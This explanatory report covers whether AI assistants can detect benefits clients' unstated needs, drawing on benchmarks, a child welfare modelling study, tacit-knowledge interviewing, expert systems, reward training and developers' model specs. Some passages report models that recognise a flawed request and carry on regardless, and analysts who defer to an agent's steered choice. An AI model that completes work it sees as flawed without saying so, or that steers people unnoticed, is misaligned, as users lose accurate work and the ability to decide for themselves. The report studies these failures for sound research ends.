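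Of the 86 answers that described the problem without fixing it, 63 included a warning that the predictions didn't estimate what would happen without an investigation. That is an honest way to follow a literal request. A statistician could act on the warning, but a busy manager might not. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

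The models' success also depended on the subject. Given only the basic request, the new models wrote target-aligned code in 78 percent of answers about a job-training program but in only 2 percent about a healthcare program. The researchers suspect that the models had learned from the many published analyses of the job-training data. The healthcare mistake would also have mattered less, because fewer than 1 percent of the patients had been in the program. Still, an assistant that handles a problem correctly in a well-known setting may miss it in a less familiar one.

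### Is it information, skill or disposition?

Tools more than tripled a model's score in the simulated town, so the model had mainly lacked information. It could not have worked out by reasoning alone whether Lin Wei was busy, just as an assistant cannot work out by reasoning alone whether two sisters cook separately.

Some of the older models in the child welfare study lacked the skill to work out from the description which method they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano wrote no target-aligned code in 30 attempts each, even with the short description, but both succeeded every time when Zhang and Coston told them which cases to train on. When models reject true assumptions about cancer, the failure is also mainly one of skill, or of finding good evidence, because more willingness to challenge the user would make it worse.

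Disposition is the best explanation when a model recognises a problem and carries on regardless, as GPT-6 Astra did. It probably also explains most of the generic endings in ProactBench, though a model may sometimes have lacked the skill to come up with anything useful. Training can improve both skill and disposition, so we can't tell from IntentFlow's gains which of them Qwen3-30B lacked beforehand.

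The newest models in these studies could fix the child welfare problem but often didn't unless prompted. If the same is true in benefits work, instructions about when to look beyond the request may help more now than they would have with older models. This is a guess based on one technical task, and an instruction that works for a statistician's request may not work in a long conversation with someone frightened of losing her food benefits.

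### How much do test users resemble benefits clients?

ProactBench built its 198 conversations from only 25 situations, about work, sport, the arts, travel and food, and its users were much more cooperative than many benefits clients. Some were hostile or evasive, but the planner still made sure that each user revealed the necessary clues, and another model had checked beforehand that those clues were enough to infer the hidden goal. Real clients may not reveal enough clues. The woman whose son was hiding from a gang, for example, gave her adviser no clue to the cause of her rent arrears until they had worked together for some time.

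The fixed conversations also don't show what happens after a model asks a good question. A model could pass by asking about something the user had only implied, but the user never answered because their next message was already written. Much of an adviser's skill is in following up, as when the Citizens Advice adviser went on to ask specifically about the oxygen.

Xie and colleagues' transcripts are closer to real life because people actually spoke the words, but the speakers were in meetings, lectures and everyday conversations. They had less reason than a benefits client to worry that an honest answer would cost them money. They could also ignore a bad suggestion without much consequence, while a client who acts on one may miss a deadline or report the wrong thing to the agency.

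Success on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an assistant would find a benefits client's unstated needs. Failure is stronger evidence that it would not, because a model that misses a clue a cooperative user has just typed is unlikely to catch one that a client mentions once in the middle of a long story about something else.

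## Can caseworkers' tacit knowledge be drawn out of them?

Some navigators catch a clue that a client mentions only once, in the middle of a long story. They may not be able to explain how they do it, so asking them may not be enough to teach an AI assistant to do the same.

### What people know but can't put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example that we can recognize a friend's face in a crowd of thousands but usually can't explain how. He added that the police had partly solved this problem by having witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witnesses already knew the face but needed a better way to describe it. Similarly, a navigator who can't explain what makes a client's story sound incomplete may still be able to say which of two stories does.

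The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it or have never been asked. Moira's colleague at the Portsmouth hospital, for example, only had to mention his worry about the housing letter for her to settle it. Interviews work well for this kind. But experienced workers often don't realise what others lack, so it also helps to sit a newcomer beside them and write down what the newcomer asks.

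Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. In casework, it includes hearing a hesitation and judging how long to let a silence last. An interviewer can find out which cues an adviser uses, but describing a hesitation doesn't teach anyone else to hear it. An assistant that receives only typed text won't receive that cue.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. Collins's example is riding a bicycle in traffic, where the unwritten rules differ between cities. Caseworkers need this knowledge to ask about money without sounding accusatory, or to know when colleagues would see flexibility as falsifying a record. One expert can't speak for the whole community, and its standards change, so researchers would have to ask several people and keep going back. Collins doubted that machines could acquire this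 knowledge without living in society. Language models have picked up a good deal of it from text, but staff in a particular office write down very little of what they consider reasonable.

### Asking about one real case

A navigator who is asked how she interviews clients will probably give the textbook answer about trust and open questions. The critical decision method avoids that answer by asking about a single event. The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues described it in 1989, after research with fire commanders. Most versions have four steps. Suppose a researcher uses them to interview the navigator who helped the 67-year-old with her SNAP award.

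The researcher first asks the navigator for a case in which her experience made a difference, because a routine one wouldn't reveal much. The navigator chooses the case of the woman who wanted to appeal and tells the story without interruption. In this version, she saw that the client was over 60, asked about medical costs and helped her report them.

Then, as they build a timeline of the events, the navigator remembers reading the award letter before she asked anything about health. She also remembers the client saying that she always paid the pharmacy before she bought food, which the first version had left out.

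The researcher now asks about the moment when the navigator decided to ask about medical costs instead of starting on the appeal. The navigator says she had noticed that the letter showed no medical deduction, and the client had mentioned the pharmacy. The researcher asks what else she had considered. She says the agency might have miscounted the client's income, so she had checked that figure first. When the researcher asks what a new colleague would have done, she says they would probably have looked up the deadline and printed the appeal form.

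Finally, the researcher changes the facts and asks what the navigator would have done. If the client had been 45 and not disabled, the navigator would have asked whether another program could pay for the prescriptions, since the deduction wouldn't apply. If the deadline had been the next day, she would have filed the appeal first and asked about costs afterwards. If the client had already told the agency about the costs, she would have supported the appeal. If the client's daughter had been in the room, she would have found a way to ask in private.

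A listener would have learned from the first version to ask older clients about medical costs. The full interview also covers what to check before asking, when to reverse the order, and when the client was right to want an appeal.

The answers may still be wrong. The navigator may say the remark about the pharmacy prompted her question when she asks every older client the same thing and remembers the remark only because it seems to explain the question. Interviewing her the same day, with her notes in front of her, would reduce the risk.

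The method also can't recover a cue the navigator missed, and people tend to choose stories in which they did well. Follow-up calls to clients, like Moorhead and Robinson's, could help. A researcher could tell the advisers about any problems the calls uncovered and ask how they had understood their conversation with the client at the time.

### How much do experts leave out?

Richard Clark, an educational psychologist, and his colleagues have estimated that experts explaining a task can leave out as much as 70 percent of what a learner needs. Much of the evidence comes from technical work such as surgery. To measure omissions, researchers typically combine several experts' accounts into one list and count how many of the items each expert mentioned. That makes sense for an operation, where most surgeons have to do roughly the same things. But two good navigators may conduct an interview quite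 differently, so the 70 percent figure is a poor guide to how much either would omit.

Caseworkers probably still leave out a lot. For example, the complications of requesting medical records came up only when the Danish caseworkers talked about real clients.

### The benefits computers of the 1980s

Long before language models, British researchers tried to put benefits expertise into computers by building expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to a user's answers. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) recalls that research funders thought it would be simple to build one for law, either by translating the legislation into code or by taking some experts away for a few days and having them lay out the rules.

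In 1982, the Department of Health and Social Security, which then ran British benefits, was developing a small computer to show members of the public what they might claim. A minister told Parliament she expected it to cost about £80,000, not counting staff time, according to Hansard (1982). The department put machines in some local offices. A review of benefits programs in *New Technology in the Human Services* (1989) cites a study of 398 people who tried them, most of whom preferred the computer's calculation to one by an official or a professional helper. But the department then seems to have given up on computers for claimants and concentrated on a system for its own staff.

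The DHSS Demonstrator was a more ambitious, five-year research project in the government's Alvey computing programme. It focused on Supplementary Benefit, the main means-tested benefit of the time. The partners were the companies ICL and Logica, Imperial College, and the universities of Lancaster and Surrey. *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, describes the partners' plans for one system for the clerks who assessed claims and another to advise claimants.

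Bench-Capon and colleagues at Imperial also encoded the law in a separate project. Two people who had never done this before covered about 90 percent of the relevant legislation in around two months, using some 450 logical statements. But the team recognised that, besides the law, an advice system would need to include the department's current attitude to various questions, the kinds of claim that had succeeded before, and a particular client's chances.

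A clerk and an adviser could need different knowledge to apply the same phrase in the law. Claimants didn't have to be available for work if they were caring for a "severely disabled person". A clerk could settle this by checking whether the disabled person received a benefit called Attendance Allowance. An adviser might not have access to that record and would then need another way to find out.

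In April 1988, the government replaced Supplementary Benefit with Income Support, so the law these researchers had been modelling was no longer in force. According to Morgan's *Social welfare benefits and technology*, one reason for the change was to make benefits easier to computerise, and the new scheme lacked the old one's discretion. The change removed some of the judgement that the old benefit had required.

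Leith blames the wider failure of legal expert systems on the belief that law is just a set of rules, and on designers who knew little about their users' needs. Fear of liability also discouraged companies from selling such systems to the public. Leith attacked this research at the time, so he is hardly neutral. His verdict is too harsh for programs that only calculated benefits. Advisers used them to check the department's decisions, and a later issue of New Technology in the Human Services counted them among the most visible successes of computing in social services.

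Those programs did arithmetic well but sometimes didn't collect the right facts. The 1989 reviewers found that Maximiser II, one of the leading packages, had a question about whether clients paid maintenance but none about whether they received it, which matters to many single parents. It also didn't establish early which member of a couple should make the claim. An experienced adviser could have made up for both gaps, but a client using the program alone probably couldn't have.

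Baldwinson (2013), in *Universal Credit*, remembers a group of voluntary organisations that gave up on calculators after starting with the simplest benefit, Child Benefit, and finding that it had about 30 rules. The group decided that more trained people would be a better answer. Judging by the successful packages, it was too pessimistic about the calculations, but entering the facts into the computer remained difficult. In 1994, there was still no official self-service calculator, and the Benefits Agency was asking whether the public would want one that required so much data entry, according to Hansard (1994).

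The idea of building expert systems for benefits law has come up repeatedly. Treloar (2005) told other advisers in *electronic advice* that the Legal Services Commission, which ran legal aid in England and Wales, was looking for a company to build one for debt and benefits law. Someone who had been involved in the Alvey project almost 40 years earlier wrote on rightsnet (2023) that putting benefits law into code "hasn't yet been shown to work".

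Most of these projects started from written material, so they provide little evidence about whether advisers can explain their skills. Even the Demonstrator's advice system started from advice workers' handbooks. Bench-Capon and colleagues mention an earlier program based on how one expert applied the law in practice, but handbooks and legislation were easier to obtain.

### Learning from what experts do

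Another approach is to use language models to study experts' behaviour instead of asking experts to explain it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used real online conversations with pupils aged roughly six to eleven, each ending just after the pupil made a mistake. For each mistake, they had the reply a novice tutor sent and one an expert teacher wrote later.

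An earlier research team interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues compared this framework with guidance from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they asked to extract the experts' thinking process. In one version, the model had no conversations to read and relied on its training. In another, it read 320 conversations, with both replies to each mistake. In a third, it read the same conversations but had to produce exactly three steps, like the human framework.

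They then tested each set of guidance in two ways. First, they had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes with each set of guidance and with none. Second, they recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, of whom 456 remained after exclusions. They showed each person one set of guidance or none and asked for replies to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and also scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

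| Guidance | Gain in the model's replies over no guidance | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Experts' own framework | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Model without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Model with conversations, three steps required | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Model with conversations, free format | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The free-format guidance based on conversations did best in both tests. It beat the experts' framework by about a quarter of a point when the model wrote the replies and by half a point when novices did. The negative figure means that novices with this guidance scored slightly higher than the experts, though the difference was well within chance. Guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did about as well as the experts' framework, so the expert interviews apparently added little to what the model could already write.

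#### Did the model find something tacit?

Cho and colleagues conclude that the model captured knowledge the experts had struggled to articulate, but their breakdown of the scores suggests that it did better mainly because its replies were more caring. Its advantage over the experts' framework was clear on that measure, but the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant in either test.

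The model's guidance was for tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and end with encouragement. About 60 percent of the replies novices wrote with this guidance opened with something like "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouraging the pupil was only one of many strategies. But experts could easily have told a novice to start with praise, so this looks like relational knowledge that wasn't emphasised in the earlier interviews.

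A further test supports this reading. When the researchers gave GPT-4o general tips for tutors from two university websites, its replies scored about the same overall as replies based on the conversations. The tips did at least as well on caring, but the conversation-based guidance scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness. The conversations therefore seem to have taught the model something about mathematics tutoring that the general tips lacked, though the experts' framework may have contained much of it too. Adding one line about encouragement to that framework might have closed most of the gap, and would have been a fairer test of what experts can explain.

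The two kinds of guidance also differed in form. The framework listed possible errors, strategies and intentions without explaining when to choose each, while the model wrote direct instructions. A novice would find the instructions easier to follow even if both kinds of guidance drew on the same knowledge.

The scores seem reasonably sound. Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the replies, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.71 overall, but only 0.54 for usefulness. The main results also held when the researchers used xAI's Grok as the judge, and when newer Claude models did all the steps. With a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the experts' framework did better. But no pupil read any of the new replies, so we don't know which guidance would have helped children learn.

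### Would this work with casework?

In the tutoring conversations, the mistake was visible in the text. Cho and colleagues started with 280 test conversations and dropped 158, mostly because the original mathematics problem wasn't clear from the text. That was sensible for their purposes, but in benefits work, an assistant most needs to learn from the conversations where something important is missing. If a navigator never asks about the pharmacy, her transcript will look like a competent discussion of an appeal, and a model trained on it may learn to discuss appeals without learning to ask about the pharmacy.

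Deciding whose behaviour to copy would also be harder. Long experience was a poor predictor of skill in the Swedish employment study, and navigators seldom learn about needs they overlooked. A model trained on their transcripts could learn bad habits along with good ones.

Weber and Taneja, who work for a company that develops AI agents, point out in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) that any limited set of observations fits many accounts of how a professional thinks. A navigator who asks every older client about health costs might be thinking of the SNAP deduction, Medicaid or both. To find out which, we would have to watch her with a different client, such as a disabled 45-year-old, or ask her.

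The two approaches could make up for each other's weaknesses. A model could read transcripts and propose several reasons why a navigator asked a particular question. The navigator could then choose among them, as Polanyi's witnesses chose among noses, and correct them using cases with different facts. A follow-up call to the client would show what both had missed. This would take far more work than giving a model a folder of old transcripts, and it still wouldn't capture much of what a caseworker sees or hears.

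### What caseworkers refuse to write down

Many agencies don't have transcripts and would have to rely on case records. *We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) found that a Danish job centre's records left out much of what its caseworkers thought about their clients. The researchers spent four weeks there over seven months, observing and interviewing seven caseworkers. Colleagues on the same project were trying to predict long-term unemployment from the centre's data.

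The law gave caseworkers two main categories. A "2.2" was ready to work and had to apply for jobs, while a "2.3" faced other problems and had fewer duties. Caseworkers found these too crude, so they talked to each other about "light" and "heavy" clients, the "best" 2.3s, and the "coming" 2.3s, who were waiting for the documents they needed to change category. These labels affected what happened to people. One caseworker invited only the best 2.3s to the job skills course they ran.

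They also affected how caseworkers applied the rules. A "heavy" 2.2 whom the researchers call Lene was supposed to apply for two jobs a week, but she found it hard just to get up in the morning. Her caseworker asked for two applications over two weeks instead. The caseworker knew the law didn't allow this but thought that reporting Lene for a penalty would achieve nothing and might push her over the edge.

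A model trained on the official records could learn the wrong pattern from such cases. One man was still classified as 2.2 after eight years without work because the centre lacked the medical evidence to move him to another category. The model would classify him as ready for a job, although his caseworker plainly didn't think he was. The developers also needed to know whether a case had ended in a job, but the most common reasons recorded for closing a category were "other" and a change to another category.

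The caseworkers could have recorded their labels but chose not to. Clients had a right to read their files, and one caseworker asked how anyone would feel to find themselves described as "heavy". They also worried that outsiders would misunderstand the labels, or that a label would stick after the client had changed. One caseworker had taken over the case of a man whom a colleague called aggressive, and didn't find him aggressive at all. They were also reluctant partly because they didn't want an AI system to predict people's futures, and knew that it couldn't do so properly without this information.

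These are good reasons to keep a passing impression out of a permanent file, but secrecy also harms clients. The caseworkers' private categories included "the lazy" and "the psychopaths", and a client can't challenge a label she doesn't know about. A better record would state what the caseworker observed and did in response, such as "couldn't get up for morning appointments, so we agreed on fewer applications". Lene could read that and dispute it. But her caseworker might still refuse to write it, because it would document a breach of the rules.

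Researchers face the same difficulty in interviews. A caseworker who explains a workaround, or the "tinkering" that kept Marianne housed, may be admitting to something her manager would forbid. She needs to know beforehand who will see her answers and whether anyone could use them against her.

### Who has to agree to a recording?

Recording conversations would capture much that case notes leave out, but clients would have to trust more people with their secrets. Weber and Taneja say that anyone who wants an AI system to learn from professional conversations must first establish a lawful basis for the observation and the rights of the people observed. Recording laws vary by place. California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent, while US federal law usually requires consent from only one participant.

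Legal consent to being recorded may not be enough. A client who needs help with food today may agree to anything the navigator asks. The navigator should make clear that refusing won't affect the help, and a colleague who isn't handling the case could ask for permission instead. The client also needs to know whether the benefits agency could obtain the recording. She might mention a partner who sometimes stays over or a relative's immigration status, and those people haven't agreed to the recording.

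Removing names protects clients only a little, because people in a small town might still recognise the mother whose son was too frightened of a gang to leave the house. It can also make the record less useful, as the Canadian researchers found when their model couldn't tell which parent a note described. The critical decision method has an advantage because the navigator can describe a case from memory and leave out or change details that don't affect the decision, though the researcher then learns only what the navigator noticed.

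Asking permission also changes which conversations researchers can collect. Clients who are ashamed, afraid of losing benefits or worried about immigration officials are more likely to refuse, and those who agree may say less once the recording starts. An assistant trained on the remaining conversations would have fewer examples of clients who find it hard to say what they need.

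## Can these skills be written down for an AI assistant to follow?

Even after a navigator explains when she asks clients about medical costs, a developer still has to get an AI assistant to ask at the same times. The developer could write a fixed checklist, a general standard or some worked examples for the assistant to read before each conversation. The developer could also train the model on simulated conversations and reward it when they go well, so that it learns when to ask without written instructions.

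For the 67-year-old who wants to appeal her SNAP award, the four might look like this:

| Form | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Checklist | If the client is 60 or over, or disabled, ask what she pays for medicines, treatment, insurance and travel to appointments. If it comes to more than $35 a month, ask whether she has told the agency. |
| General standard | Before helping with a request, consider whether something else would serve the client better. Ask about it if her answer could change your advice. |
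| Worked examples | A client of 67 wants to appeal. Her award letter shows no medical deduction, so the navigator asks about her costs before discussing the appeal. Another client has already reported the same costs, so the navigator helps her appeal. |
| Training | Simulated clients, some with unreported medical costs that they rarely mention unless asked. The model earns a point if the client reports the costs, and loses a little for each question. |

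### What a checklist catches and misses

A checklist works well when the facts that should prompt a question are predictable. Moorhead and Robinson found further problems in half the clients they telephoned, using little more than a list with examples. A supervisor can also quickly check a transcript to see whether the assistant asked the question.

But the checklist in the table has a gap. A 40-year-old who applies with her 70-year-old father may be able to deduct his medical costs, but the assistant wouldn't ask about them because the client is under 60. The developer could change "the client" to "anyone in the household", but that would still miss a widow with her late husband's hospital bills. Each correction makes the list longer, and a long list can crowd out the conversation. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their written instructions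 so they don't overload the model with context.

Mechanical rules can also match a word in a request without addressing what the person needs. Nava's *Experimenting with AI-powered tools in public benefits* (2024) describes a referral tool that relied on keyword searches. When researchers asked it for postpartum support, it suggested Alcoholics Anonymous and a divorce education program, probably because of the word "support".

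### What developers already ask of their models

A general standard gives the model a purpose and leaves it to work out what that requires in each case. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on such standards and already ask their models to look beyond the literal request.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new text, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases the user didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the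 user's judgment with its own.

OpenAI says the model should raise information or consequences the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it later, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually choose as their decision. By that standard, an assistant should tell the 67-year-old about the medical deduction and still help her appeal if she wants to.

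Anthropic's guidance, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), similarly asks Claude to consider a user's "final goals" as well as the immediate request. If someone asks it to fix one bug in a program, it should point out any others it notices but not necessarily fix them. The document also warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and it counts unnecessary warnings and too many clarifying questions on simple tasks as faults.

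So the developers already want something close to what a good navigator does, but models often don't do it, as their low end-of-task scores in ProactBench suggest. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The standards also can't supply specialist knowledge. An assistant that doesn't know that pharmacy bills can matter for SNAP won't know to raise them, even if its developer wants it to consider overlooked consequences.

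Supervisors would also find a general standard harder to enforce than a checklist. An assistant that doesn't ask about medical costs may have judged that the answer wouldn't matter, and two reviewers could disagree about whether that was reasonable. Askell and Carlsmith accept that relying on judgment makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. They still prefer it in most cases, partly because they think training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour elsewhere. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when people discussed their emotions, even when this didn't help, it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. They present this as their current understanding and give no experimental evidence for it, but the risk is plausible for a benefits assistant trained to tell everyone to consult a lawyer.

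### Examples need hard cases

With worked examples, the model has to infer which facts mattered and look for them in a new case. Examples can therefore capture things that are awkward to state as rules, such as checking the award letter before asking about health, or filing the appeal first if the deadline is tomorrow. The critical decision method draws these details out of experienced workers.

However, the model may infer the wrong thing. From the 67-year-old's case alone, it could learn to ask older women about their pharmacy bills. The second client in the table helps because the only difference is that she has already reported her costs, which changes the right advice. A third example might be a client who understands what the deduction is worth but doesn't want to show anyone her prescriptions.

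Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's new Model Spec is that in many of its examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) includes one such example, in which an AI agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Almost anyone would agree, so the example doesn't help with a closer call, such as whether to ask a frightened client a sixth question.

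### Training on where a conversation leads

Developers often train models by rewarding single replies. That favours a clear, complete explanation of how to appeal, even if the client needed to hear about something else. CollabLLM, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards a reply according to where it is likely to lead. A second language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from that point. The researchers score each continuation and average the results:

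*reward for a reply = average over the continuations of (success at the task + quality of the interaction − length penalty)*

Suppose a developer applies a simpler version to the 67-year-old, giving one point if she reports her medical costs and deducting 0.05 if the assistant asks about them. If the assistant explains the appeal, she mentions the pharmacy unprompted and then reports her costs in one of four continuations, so the average score is 0.25. If the assistant asks about her costs, she reports them in three of four and declines to discuss them in the other. The average is then 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, so training makes the assistant more likely to ask.

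If the deduction were more than 0.50, the model would learn not to ask. Someone therefore has to decide how much of a client's patience an extra $90 a month is worth, and clients don't see the number that person chooses. The results also depend on the simulated clients. If every older client in the simulation has unreported costs, the model may learn to keep asking long after a real client has said she has none.

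In Wu and colleagues' own trial, 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Those who worked with CollabLLM were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time. The method can also turn a few cases into many training examples. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) used it to expand 200 mathematics problems into about 5,000. A benefits organisation might be able to collect 200 good cases, but clients' cases often lack the computer-checkable answers that mathematics problems usually have.

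#### What later researchers changed

*CollabSciReM* (2026) adapted the method to conversations about science. It found that a general reward for collaboration favoured short replies, so it scored scientific rigour, conversational quality and efficiency separately. Experts found significantly more novelty and fewer invented claims in the new model's responses. But the gains were strongest on material close to the training data. On some tests the new model did worse than one trained with the general reward, and several differences could have been due to chance.

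A benefits assistant would probably need a specialised reward too, with separate scores for finding the need, stating the rule correctly and respecting a refusal. Otherwise a pleasant conversation that ended with the wrong form might score well. The CollabSciReM results also give some reason to doubt that a skill learned only from SNAP conversations would carry over to housing.

A model can also ask useful questions too rarely for training to reinforce them. If it never asks about medical costs, for example, training can't reward it for asking. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem in teams of AI agents that must share what they know. When asking for information would be the best next step, the researchers add a few demonstrations of the request for the model to imitate. A developer could use navigators' own questions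 as demonstrations.

Other researchers have changed how the model is trained. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026) rewards film recommendation systems for turns that reduce their uncertainty about what the user would like. According to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), CollabLLM trains on fixed conversation logs, so the model doesn't have to deal with the results of its own earlier replies. The paper instead has the model talk to a simulated user trained for the role. This matters in casework because a clumsy early question may make a client much more guarded.

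### Can instructions ever be complete?

In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that a plan never fully determines what someone does. A canoeist can study the rapids and choose a route between the rocks, but once in the water has to respond to the current. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position, but even a more detailed plan couldn't include everything needed to steer the boat.

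Suchman, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system for the first time. The system's designers had given it a plan for each copying job, and it treated people's actions as steps in that plan. It could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button or closing a cover, and couldn't hear people asking each other what had gone wrong. If they misunderstood an instruction but did something that matched the expected step, the system continued as if they had followed the instruction correctly.

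The main objection to writing down a navigator's skill is that following any rule requires recognising when it applies. Even an instruction to ask a question when the answer could change the advice requires the assistant to recognise such a case. The developer could add a rule for recognising one, but the assistant would then need to know when that rule applied.

The best reply is that language models can generalise, which the photocopier couldn't. A model that has read about the 67-year-old can often recognise the similarity to a disabled client with high taxi fares, even if nobody wrote a rule about taxis. The newest models Zhang and Coston tested always chose a suitable method once they were given a short description of what the child welfare predictions were for.

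That answers much of Suchman's objection to checklists, but less of her point about what a machine can perceive. An assistant that receives only typed text is still like the photocopier in some ways, because it would miss a client asking her sister what a question means. The same models also did worse on healthcare than on job training, which suggests that they generalise unevenly.

Suchman thought plans had some use, and developers can combine fixed rules, general standards and training. A fixed rule suits steps that hardly vary, such as warning every new SNAP applicant about the interview. A general standard with hard examples is better for deciding whether a request is misframed. Training makes most sense if instructions aren't enough, as with the models that stayed silent in Xie and colleagues' test.

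### Should an assistant bend the rules?

Most people would probably sympathise with the caseworker who broke the rules to ease Lene's job-search duties. If AI assistants always apply the rules strictly while human workers make exceptions, clients who rely on the assistants will be treated more harshly.

But an assistant that bends a rule for one client may do so for thousands, which amounts to a new policy that nobody has approved. It can't take responsibility if an auditor objects, and the client may have to repay the money. Bending rules also often involves a false or misleading record, and Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone. Before the October rewrite, OpenAI argued that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what was good for society, it would be ruling on moral questions very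 broadly.

The case against is stronger, but much of what looks like rule-bending is legal. Moira's single letter satisfied the council's requirements, and SNAP workers may accept a homeless client's plausible account of her shelter costs. An assistant should know about this flexibility and tell clients how to ask for it. If a client needs something the law doesn't clearly permit, the assistant should refer her to a caseworker who can make the decision and take responsibility for it.

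### Guessing at abuse or immigration status

Good advisers notice hints of domestic violence. An assistant that ignored these hints could leave someone in danger or fail to mention available help. U.S. states, for example, can excuse victims from some requirements for TANF cash aid.

A wrong guess can insult the client, and even a correct one can endanger her if her partner reads her messages. Guessing at immigration status from a surname or a language is worse, because it treats people differently based on a stereotype. The guess may also stay in the assistant's memory. According to KIberblick, OpenAI wants its models to distinguish what users have told them from what they have inferred, and to ask or state their assumption when a matter is sensitive. The models also shouldn't reveal private facts in the wrong setting, such as by mentioning a user's pregnancy in a message drafted for her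 colleagues. A letter to a landlord needs the same care if a client has mentioned violence.

An assistant can often avoid guessing by giving everyone the same information. It could tell all applicants, "Some rules are different for people who aren't safe at home. I can explain them, and you don't have to tell me if they apply to you." It could also tell every family that people who aren't claiming SNAP for themselves don't have to give their immigration status.

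Some clients will skim past a general notice, so the assistant should still respond to what they write. If a woman types that her partner gets angry whenever she spends money, the assistant could ask whether this is a safe place to talk before asking anything about him. It would be following up on something she chose to mention, and she could change the subject.

### How far should it steer a client's choice?

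A client who asks for advice usually wants more than a neutral list. If the 67-year-old can raise her SNAP benefit weeks sooner by reporting her medical costs than by appealing, an assistant that gives both options equal weight is unfair to her because it withholds the most useful information it has.

An assistant can influence people without their noticing by what it mentions first or leaves out. If it favors one program, that influence reaches everyone who uses it. Swiss caseworkers chose programs for their clients about as well as chance would have, so experts' confidence isn't a good reason for an assistant to steer people.

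It seems reasonable for an assistant to recommend an option, and explain why, when that option clearly serves a goal the client has stated. If the choice depends on how much she values something, the assistant should explain the trade-off and let her decide. If she rejects the recommendation, the assistant should help with what she asked for. Askell and Carlsmith similarly want Claude to voice its concerns about a fix a programmer requests, then attempt it anyway.

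### When the agency owns the assistant

Clients may assume that a friendly assistant is on their side even when it belongs to the agency that decides their claim. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits for its models, developers give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin notes that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that developers can change. An agency might therefore tell its assistant to answer only the question asked.

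Such limits are defensible, because an assistant with a narrow job may make fewer mistakes and agencies have a duty to prevent wrong payments. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the organisations that deploy it (operators) without demanding a justification. However, Anthropic's constitution for Claude doesn't let operators turn Claude against its users, and by default Claude should tell people what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere.

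An agency's assistant should do more than that, because an agency that replaces the SNAP interview with software should still have a duty to explore unclear or missing information. Before asking about money or the household, the assistant should also say who runs it and who can read the conversation. Otherwise a client who thinks she is talking to someone like a navigator might mention a partner who sometimes stays over.

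Keeping all conversations secret from the agency would protect clients, but it could cost them money. As in the West Virginia case, a client may mention her medical costs without the agency counting them as reported. The assistant should ask, "Do you want me to report this to the agency?" and then confirm whether it has done so.

### When to hand over to a person

Askell and Carlsmith think clear rules make most sense when mistakes are severe, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people might try to manipulate the model. At least one of these conditions applies to several situations in benefits work, so the instruction to hand over should be a fixed rule even if most of the assistant's other instructions are general.

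| Situation | What the assistant can do first | Who should take over |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may be in danger | Check that it is safe to continue, and give emergency contacts | An emergency or domestic violence service |
| A claim could affect an immigration case | Explain the general rules without asking about anyone's status | An immigration lawyer |
| A failed appeal could leave the client in debt | Explain the deadlines and draft the hearing request | A legal aid adviser |
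| The client needs an exception that the rules don't clearly allow | Gather the facts that support it | A caseworker with the authority to decide |
| The agency will speak only to someone with standing | Prepare a summary and the documents | The client or her authorized representative |

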